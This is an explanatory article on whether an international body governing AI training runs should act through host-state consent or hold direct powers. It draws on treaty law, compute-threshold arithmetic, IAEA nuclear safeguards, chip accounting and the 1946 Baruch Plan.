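# International Authority over AI Developers: Host-State Consent or Direct Power

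## Authority over states, authority over firms, and limits on training runs

International authority over AI developers is the power that a joint body of states would hold over the firms and public bodies that train large AI models. It would apply mainly to training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. States would agree on a limit to the size of a run, and the joint body would make sure developers kept to it.

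Suppose a developer is training a model on thousands of chips in a data centre in a particular country, and at its present pace the run is suspected to be a few days from exceeding the limit on training runs. Who should have the right to enter the data centre and check, and who should have the power to order the developer to stop?

Under consent-based authority, an international body can reach a developer only through the agreement and cooperation of its host state, the state where the developer or its data centre operates. The body takes its suspicion to the host state, which admits inspectors and issues the order under its own law, much as states admit nuclear inspectors under agreements they have signed. Under direct authority, the body can inspect a developer, give it orders or penalise it without a new decision by the host state.

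As of December 2026, no worldwide body holds either kind of authority over AI training. The new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, is a platform for exchange that will put no "unnecessary" restrictions on its members' AI development (海口网, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 2026). Governments and the UN have also made appeals. In September, for example, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a common framework (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

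### How a treaty reaches a firm

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. According to *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), international law generally leaves states free to do what they have not agreed to give up, but customary law requires them to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other states, and to notify those affected if harm occurs anyway. A government could meet both duties and still let a developer train a model of any size. A limit on training runs therefore needs a treaty that includes the states where the large data centres are.

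After signing an international agreement, a state often still has to approve it through a domestic procedure. Foreign ministers and other envoys signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that almost four months later China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the text, through the Standing Committee of its legislature. Russia approved it by government decree, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. Each state consents by its own procedure and in its own time, even though the organisation requires very little of anyone.

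Developers are not parties to treaties, so treaties ordinarily reach them through national law. Under Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, every member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids to states, and must back the ban with criminal law. A chemical company that breaks the ban faces prosecution in its own country. Similarly, to limit training runs under a treaty, each state would pass a statute and a national regulator would apply it to developers.

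Whether a developer is private or public also affects who is at fault when it exceeds the limit. Chesterman points out that a private company's conduct does not generally count as the conduct of the state. If a private developer exceeded the limit, it would break national law, but the host state would break the treaty only if it had failed in its duty to prevent or punish the excess. If a public laboratory that exercises governmental authority exceeded the limit, the state itself would break the treaty. An international body that deals only with states therefore has a weaker complaint about a private developer, because it has to show that the government did too little.

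The main reason to work through states is that they already have the police, courts and regulators. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts how, in June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body had the power to give that order. The order concerned the use of finished models, and whether the same powers would cover a training run is a question of US law. Biometric Update describes a layered arrangement taking shape for AI, in which the UN coordinates while national governments write and enforce the obligations. Guterres likewise asked for compatible national approaches rather than a single shared approach,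 according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

A developer can also allow outside inspection voluntarily. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a "Paris call" and committed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce these commitments. Voluntary access is a poor substitute for authority because the developer can withdraw it just as it nears the training limit. A host state's secrecy or export rules may also prevent a developer from showing its machines to foreigners, whatever it has promised.

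### Making a rule for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

If one state will not regulate its developers, another might try to do so. The classic case on whether a state may apply its law to foreigners' conduct abroad is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no right to apply its criminal law to a foreigner's conduct outside Turkey. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey in 1927 by its president's casting vote.

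The judges distinguished prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make law about events beyond a state's borders, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to act there. A state has wide freedom to make such law, but without permission it may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory.

A European parliament may pass a law about training runs in Texas, but it may not send an inspector there to check compliance unless the United States agrees. In the Lotus case, Turkey could try a French officer because his ship had put into a Turkish port. Developers similarly come within reach of foreign states when they sell abroad, bank abroad and buy chips from foreign suppliers, as they routinely do. The literature review *International AI Institutions* treats this as a way of governing AI without a new international body. A state regulates at home and relies on the effects elsewhere,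 either directly, as with export controls on the chip supply chain, or because firms apply a large market's rules in smaller ones too. This method has little effect on a developer that sells nothing in the regulating state and needs nothing from it.

A single training run can also have more than one host state. Biometric Update gives the example of a system that engineers build in one country and host in another, with different rules in each. If a company has its head office in one state and its data centre in a second, the second state controls physical access to the data centre, while the first may find it easier to give orders to the management. An international body would therefore need the cooperation of both states.

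### Five powers

"Authority" covers several powers, and a body can have some of them without the rest. Five matter for a limit on training runs: setting rules, demanding information, entering premises, issuing binding orders and imposing penalties. These powers differ considerably in how much they depend on control of territory.

Setting rules depends least on host-state consent. From anywhere in the world, an international body can set a limit on training runs and specify how to measure them against it. Demanding information depends more on consent. The body might ask how many chips a developer has, what they are running, and how large a model it plans to train. The developer can send the answers by post, but somebody must be able to penalize it if the answers are late or false.

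Entering premises is different in kind, because the premises are in the host state and its police decide whether an inspector can enter.

An international authority can easily send a binding stop order across a border, but enforcing it against an unwilling developer means cutting the power or seizing the machines, which again requires the host state's cooperation. Fines are easier to enforce internationally because any state where the developer has money can collect them, if it agrees to do so. However, fines are imposed only after the violation, and a developer that expects a great deal from the finished model may treat them as a business expense.

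International organisations tend to have powers at the mild end of this range. *International AI Institutions* groups the bodies that scholars have proposed as templates for AI into seven models, with functions such as building scientific consensus, coordinating policy, running joint research and distributing benefits. Only one of the seven focuses on enforcing standards or restrictions. Chesterman similarly observes that most international organisations are weak by design, with a secretariat that manages them and member states that make the decisions.

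A body could also hold some of the five powers directly and others only with the host state's consent. For example, it might have direct authority to demand information from developers but need the host state's consent for every visit. Calling a proposal "direct" or "consent-based" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which power is meant.

### Three points of consent

It would be easy to conclude that one design respects the sovereignty of states and the other overrides it. But direct authority has to come from somewhere, and it too begins with a treaty. The European Commission can fine model developers under the EU's AI Act only because the member states ratified treaties that allow such a thing. Likewise the UN Security Council, which Chesterman calls an outlier among international bodies for its "real teeth", can impose economic sanctions or authorise force against a state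 that objects, because every UN member accepted the Council's powers when it joined. (The five permanent members, which include the United States and China, accepted them along with a veto.)

The designs differ in when a state can say no. Under consent-based authority, a state can decline to join the regime, refuse any individual inspection or order, and leave. Under direct authority, it can still decline to join, or leave later, but by joining it agrees in advance to inspections and orders whose time, place and target it does not yet know.

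A state keeps a limited right to leave in either case. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, it may withdraw as the treaty allows or with the agreement of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty limiting training runs could therefore make withdrawal slow but not impossible, since a government determined to leave will do so even if it breaks the law.

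A host state that has accepted direct authority can still order its police to turn inspectors away, so its consent to each inspection may matter less than it seems. Direct authority does change the legal meaning of a refusal. Under a purely consensual arrangement, a state that refuses is using a right it kept, and others have little to complain of, whereas under direct authority it has publicly broken a promise on a particular date, which gives other states a lawful reason to respond. In practice the difference is smaller, because a consent-based treaty can also oblige its members to admit inspectors, which makes refusal a breach there too. Under such a treaty, however, the host state's officials must act before an inspection can happen, and they can be slow, ask for more evidence, or offer a visit next month. Direct authority is more reliable at preventing these delays than at preventing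 outright refusal.

A government that knows it will have no say over later inspections has more reason to refuse to join an international authority at the outset. "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members," Chesterman writes, and for that reason he regards the weakness of international law as a feature. The choice between direct power and host-state consent is therefore largely a choice between the risk that states will refuse to join and the risk that members will later refuse to let inspectors into a data centre.

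### Measuring a training run

All of this requires a limit that can be expressed as a number. The limit is usually set on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may be as mild as a requirement to notify the regulator or as severe as a ban on the training run.

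For the common type of language model there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

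Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses nearly four times the compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would finish the run in about 69 days and pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the nineteenth day. With 100,000 such chips, the run would pass the threshold before the end of the third day. If a host state then takes a week to consider an inspection request made when the run starts, it has in effect refused an inspection before the threshold, even if it eventually agrees.

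If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N in the formula should be the number in use. A token used twice in training counts twice. The formula works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed, because producing the attempts also takes computation. A treaty would have to specify whether all of this computation counts. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

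Limits on training runs use compute, even though the worry is about what models can do, because a developer can calculate compute before the run starts, when there is no model to test. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and large amounts require expensive hardware that only a few developers own. A compute threshold therefore identifies a small number of runs that deserve attention, but it does not measure danger, and two models on the same side of it may differ a great deal in how dangerous they are.

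### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time, a run that needs C₀ today will need

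C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after a time t. Take the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the example. With h at eight months, a developer could reach the same performance with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months, and the range of the estimate puts that moment anywhere from 10 to 27 months. A limit that once caught the model would now let its equal through. The estimate rests on how well models predict text, which is some way from the abilities that worry governments, so one should not lean on the exact figure.

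Individual cases can move faster than the average. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the Llama figure and well under 10²⁵. DeepSeek reports that its base model still did better than Meta's on most benchmarks.

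Gains in capability also increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A treaty can count the later training towards the threshold, as California does. The computing power that a model spends on answers is harder to include, since it depends on how people use the model after training. The report adds that more computing power in the initial run still improves models, so a threshold there still has some use.

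The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold periodically, but each reduction brings in smaller developers, so the body has more runs to watch and more host states to deal with. It also raises the question of who may change the threshold. If the threshold is written into the treaty, lowering it takes an amendment, and under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention an amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. With a halving time of eight months, a threshold that took two years to ratify would be eight times too high by the time it took effect.

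Some treaties do allow a majority to bind states that vote against a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, parties that fail to reach consensus can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every party. A state that joined an AI treaty on such terms would accept limits it had not yet seen, and if it later found one unacceptable, its remaining lawful option would be to withdraw.

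## The case for safeguards agreed with host states

Consent-based authority has one large working example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States founded it in 1957, and it sends inspectors into nuclear plants around the world under agreements that the host governments signed. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Less than a year later, according to the same paper, the search for a single institution had faded and many expected a patchwork of overlapping ones. Plans for an AI inspectorate have still kept appearing. They borrow from the IAEA's safeguards, which are the declarations, records and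 inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts a permitted activity to a forbidden one.

### From the safeguards agreement to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements, rather than the treaty, contain the working detail. Most follow a 1971 model text, which applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

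The state must then run a national accounting system, send the agency an opening inventory soon after the agreement takes effect, and report changes monthly. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, so that the agency can decide where to take measurements and put cameras.

To check the books, the agency and the state divide the plants into areas and draw up a balance for each one, usually once a year:

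MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock that the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and finds 109 kg at the end of the year, its MUF is 1 kg. People can count sealed fuel rods, so the MUF for them should be zero. Every measurement of liquid or powder has some error, so the MUF is hardly ever zero, and inspectors ask whether it is bigger than measurement error can explain. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material in the months between counts.

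A state can reject inspectors the agency proposes. The agency's Director General gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and under the 1971 text the state has thirty days to say whether it accepts. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If a state refuses so many inspectors that inspections become impossible, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

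Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared plants, up to an agreed amount of inspectors' time each year. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for others, though it may make some of these visits unannounced. If routine information leaves a doubt unresolved, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may extend to places the state never declared. The model text requires the state's agreement for special inspections. If the state withholds it, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. The state then has a clear duty to comply, but the agency has no means of forcing entry.

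Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, studied the IAEA as one of five security agreements with lessons for AI. They describe its Board as having 35 member states, 13 chosen for their nuclear capability and 22 elected by the agency's full membership. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. Under the model agreement, it can act without proof of a diversion if it finds that the agency cannot verify that none has occurred.

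That provision is important in a consent-based system because the host state has to cooperate at almost every step, which gives it many chances to obstruct. Under the provision, obstruction is itself grounds for a finding against the state.

After a finding of non-compliance, the Board reports the state to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off technical help and recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member, which takes a two-thirds vote. Anything harsher, such as sanctions binding on every country, requires action by the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

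### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards have a technical goal that people can check. The agency tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. It must detect the diversion early enough for others to react, so the time allowed depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

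| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Separated plutonium can be made into a bomb in weeks or less, while low-enriched uranium needs months of further enrichment, so the International Atomic Energy Agency can check it less often. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency's threshold of 8 kg allows for losses during manufacture, and some critics think it is too high for a skilled weapons programme.

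Nuclear accounting has limits. If a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the error comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Nobody could tell from the accounts alone whether one bomb's worth had gone missing. The agency depends heavily at such plants on cameras, automatic instruments and inspectors who are there most of the time.

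Neither the NPT nor the model agreement contains the table's figures. The agreement refers to "significant quantities" and leaves the agency to work out the amounts with technical advisers, so the agency can revise them without every parliament ratifying an amendment. This is attractive for AI because fixed compute thresholds go out of date quickly. However, governments would be much slower to leave a compute threshold to a secretariat, because it would decide which training runs are lawful, while a significant quantity only guides how closely inspectors look.

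### What the Additional Protocol added

The 1971 system was fairly good at checking that a state's declaration was correct but poor at checking that it was complete, because inspectors spent their time at the places the state had listed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state may add to its first.

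A state with a protocol must declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to any building on a nuclear site and to other declared places. They can also take swabs and soil samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.

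The protocol also reversed the default for accepting inspectors. Once the Board has approved an inspector, the state has three months to object. If it doesn't reply, the inspector counts as accepted, so a ministry can no longer hold up an appointment by failing to respond.

In return, states received a right to managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. A plant may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of part of a hall, provided they can still check compliance in another way.

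The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gains stronger inspection powers in a country only if that country agrees to an Additional Protocol. By the end of 2025, 28 years after the protocol was introduced, 144 countries had one in force, but others had not, including Brazil, which enriches its own uranium.

### Inspection by voluntary offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept inspection only under voluntary-offer agreements. Each government lists civilian facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect, the agency picks a few of them, and the government can take a facility off the list. The agreements do not cover military sites.

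The five nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspections began as a gesture of fairness. During the NPT negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American competitors escaped both. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection as well. Inspections under these agreements do little to constrain the five states, which already have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA prefers to spend its limited budget elsewhere.

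The most awkward part of the IAEA precedent for AI is that the agency's full procedure applies to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A limit on training runs would have to bind the United States and China above all, since their developers train the largest models. If an AI treaty copied the voluntary offers that nuclear-weapon states make to the IAEA, those two countries would choose which buildings to show, and inspections would cover everyone except the developers most likely to reach the limit. A serious treaty would therefore have to require more of the leading states than the NPT did.

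### Plans for an AI agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of existing national regulation. Each government would first require its developers to report large training runs, assess their risks, protect their models from theft, and accept audits of their data centres. Later, developers might also need the government's approval before each run. These rules would apply above a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP, which governments would raise over time so that only a few of the newest systems were covered.

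The international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Belfield proposes to reach this arrangement in five phases. Governments run the first evaluations of frontier models, the most capable ones. They then develop the network of national AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards through the series of international AI summits, and begin to monitor whether states comply. They try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase. The agency would also help its members to do research and share in the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy, to give states a reason to join other than fear. Belfield would back the agency with control over chip exports, a separate idea whose merits do not depend on inspectors.

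The earliest phases already exist in some form. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) points out that the British and American institutes test new models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, and asks why the assurance available to two countries should not be available to the other 191. He wants the UN to have a standing technical presence at the laboratories, as the IAEA has in nuclear plants. But the institutes' tests cover models that already exist. Inspecting a data centre during a training run, with a right to complain about the host government, is a much bigger step than any between the earlier phases.

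The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains articles with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also gather AI chips into registered facilities open to monitoring, except for clusters of up to about 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

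The ban's compute limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Belfield would require only scrutiny. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit, and even DeepSeek's economical V3 would exceed it about threefold. Belfield wants governments to know about frontier training and make it safer, while the MIRI team wants it to stop. The team calls its numbers best guesses that need further study, and suggests that a real treaty might leave such details to separate agreements, as the NPT left inspection details to each country and the IAEA.

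The draft's enforcement clauses go well beyond the nuclear model. Each member applies the ban through its own law, as in other consent-based designs. But if there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions" ranging from sanctions to sabotaging or destroying AI hardware, even if that country never joined. The draft therefore relies on the threat of force against non-members as well as on its members' consent.

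A proposal from US and Chinese experts is more closely linked to the two governments but much less demanding. The experts belong to a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that Melanie Sisson of Brookings had argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and called for a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

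The proposals concern the military use of AI. Despite the headline, they are not safeguards in the IAEA's sense, since they include no inspectors and no limit on training. They resemble the Cold War agreements that helped rival powers avoid an accidental war. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but they show that specialists on both sides can propose compatible rules for AI, though on a subject where neither country has to let the other into a data centre.

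### Why work through the host state

The IAEA has never needed its own force to deal with an uncooperative plant manager, because the host state has promised access and can use its police and regulators to compel companies to provide it. An AI agency built the same way could begin with a modest staff and rely on national regulators for most of the daily work.

Agreed safeguards also suit AI better than nuclear technology in one respect. Nuclear safeguards treat the state as the suspect, since a secret weapons programme is normally a government project. With training runs, the suspect may be a private company, and its government may want to know what it is doing as much as foreigners do. The host state could then be willing to help an international body that brings evidence of a breach. But if the government regards the developer as a national asset, or ordered the run, the body must monitor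 a government whose help it needs, as nuclear inspectors do.

Protecting secrets is another reason for governments to insist on consent. A visitor could steal a model more easily than 8 kg of plutonium, because a model is only a file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. A state that lets foreigners near its best models will want to know who they are and what they can connect to. Safeguards agreements already address these concerns by naming inspectors and managing their access. A body with direct authority would need similar protections, and it would have to persuade governments to trust them even though those governments could not object to a particular visitor.

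Respect for sovereignty also helps to attract members. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 states, including many that dislike one another. Fewer would probably have signed if the agency could give orders directly to their companies. Wide membership matters less for AI at the start. Belfield estimates that a regime for frontier training could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, so a treaty among a few host states would cover most of the activity. Wide membership would become important later if developers moved their data centres to countries outside the treaty.

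Supporters of safeguards can add that a weak agency may grow stronger. The IAEA's first system, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The agency extended it to large reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. The model agreement of 1971 covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, and the protocol of 1997 was designed to help detect undeclared work. If the founders had demanded the 1997 powers at the start, the agency would probably never have been created. Belfield draws a similar lesson, calling the path long but "incremental, iterative and moderate".

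The weakness of this argument is that the growth took 36 years, and the largest single improvement came only after inspectors had missed a weapons programme. If the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, governments do not have decades to learn from their mistakes with AI. And if the danger is as great as the MIRI team believes, the first serious failure might be the catastrophe the agency was supposed to prevent. The case for gradual growth is stronger for people who expect AI accidents to be limited and visible at first than for those who fear a single catastrophe.

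Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, takes a middle position in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He expects such a body to know where the largest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and to inspect them. But he concludes from the Iranian case that it would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Even if inspectors tell governments what is happening at a site, the governments may still disagree violently about what to do next.

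### Can an agency account for chips as it accounts for plutonium?

Every plan of this kind assumes that outsiders can establish what a developer has done. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. In the nuclear case, that claim rests on material accounting, so the same calculations are worth trying for chips.

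In some ways chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, more like sealed fuel rods than plutonium in solution, so an honest count has no measurement error. They also have fewer manufacturers. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. An agency could therefore compare a country's opening inventory with the sales records of a few companies, a check that the IAEA never had for uranium in the ground. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030 and expected the data centre for it to draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

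The count would not be perfect. Chips break, go back to the factory, and are resold or smuggled across borders, and many changed owners before any agency kept records. If a country had a million chips and could not account for 1 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, assuming each sustained 400 trillion operations a second as in the earlier example. A 1 per cent error could thus hide a run at the MIRI limit, much as the same error at the reprocessing plant could hide enough plutonium for ten bombs.

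The nuclear comparison fails more seriously on the nature of the forbidden act. Someone making a bomb from safeguarded plutonium has to move it from its recorded location, but a developer can carry out a forbidden training run without moving a chip. The same machines can answer customers' questions one day and train an illegal model the next, and a perfect inventory would still find them all in their racks. The nearest nuclear parallel is a declared enrichment plant, whose centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, with more passes, bomb material. Inspectors there measure the product and take swabs, because enrichment leaves particles behind. Computation leaves no such residue, only a file that the developer can copy elsewhere and delete, or continue training in another building.

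An AI agency would therefore need to account for the use of chips over time as well as their number. The quantity of interest is

C = n × r × t

where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations that each performs per second on the run, and t is the time in seconds. An inventory gives n. A chip's specifications give an upper bound for r. Neither gives t, the time that the chips spent on that run and not on something else, and t is what separates a lawful data centre from an unlawful one.

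This changes the detection times as well. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so monthly inspections of such a site might be just about adequate. But 16,000 chips would need 43 hours, and 100,000 chips about 7 hours. An agency that gave 24 hours' notice, as the IAEA does for its most sensitive plants, would arrive at the largest site after the run was over. Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP allows more time, since 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach it. Inspection visits therefore become less effective as the limit falls and data centres grow.

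The MIRI draft exempts small clusters. Sixteen chips at this speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, though they would reach the level at which monitoring begins in only 18 days. An agency could leave such a cluster alone without much risk, provided its owner did not secretly link it to hundreds of others.

The IAEA has always used much more than accounting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether each of 24 tools used by the agency's inspectors could serve for AI. Seals, cameras, item counts and checks on trade records suit chips about as well as fuel rods, but swabs for uranium particles have no obvious equivalent. To replace the swabs, an agency would probably need to monitor the chips' work continuously. The host state would then have to consent to foreign equipment that stays in the data centre and reports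 during training, which is a larger concession than a visit from inspectors it has approved by name.

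## The case for direct power over developers

Eleven years before states founded the IAEA, the United States proposed a much stronger body that would have run the world's dangerous nuclear plants itself instead of inspecting plants that others ran. The proposal failed, but several plans for AI repeat its main ideas.

### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the American proposal took shape. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on the control of atomic energy, which asked a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to design a plan. The consultants proposed an international authority that would own and control all uranium and thorium mining, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present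 a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's plan kept the international authority and added punishment for violations.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch's speech of 14 June, proposed dividing nuclear work in two. An international authority would own or manage anything that could endanger world security, such as plants that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could do the rest under licence, including work with research reactors and some power generation. The authority would keep reviewing the dividing line as science advanced.

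Baruch expected this monopoly to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. He also wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear science, because it could hardly recognise the misuse of techniques it did not understand.

Under Baruch's plan, penalties would apply to anyone who ran a dangerous project without a licence, seized one of the authority's plants or wilfully interfered with its work. Baruch suggested that the UN could also punish individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, so his plan covered people and plants as well as governments. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's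 plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, offered a convention that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of July 1946, each nation would punish violators within its own borders, so authority would rest almost entirely on state consent. Gromyko's plan would also have taken away the United States' bombs at the start, while Baruch's would have let it keep them until the control system worked. *Atomic Energy Control* reports that in August Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

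The dispute had narrowed by the end of the year. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko still refused to give up the veto over punishments, but agreed that control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". So the Soviet Union was prepared, on paper at least, to be outvoted in an international body on routine control. An order to stop one company's training run is arguably closer to routine control than to sanctions against a state.

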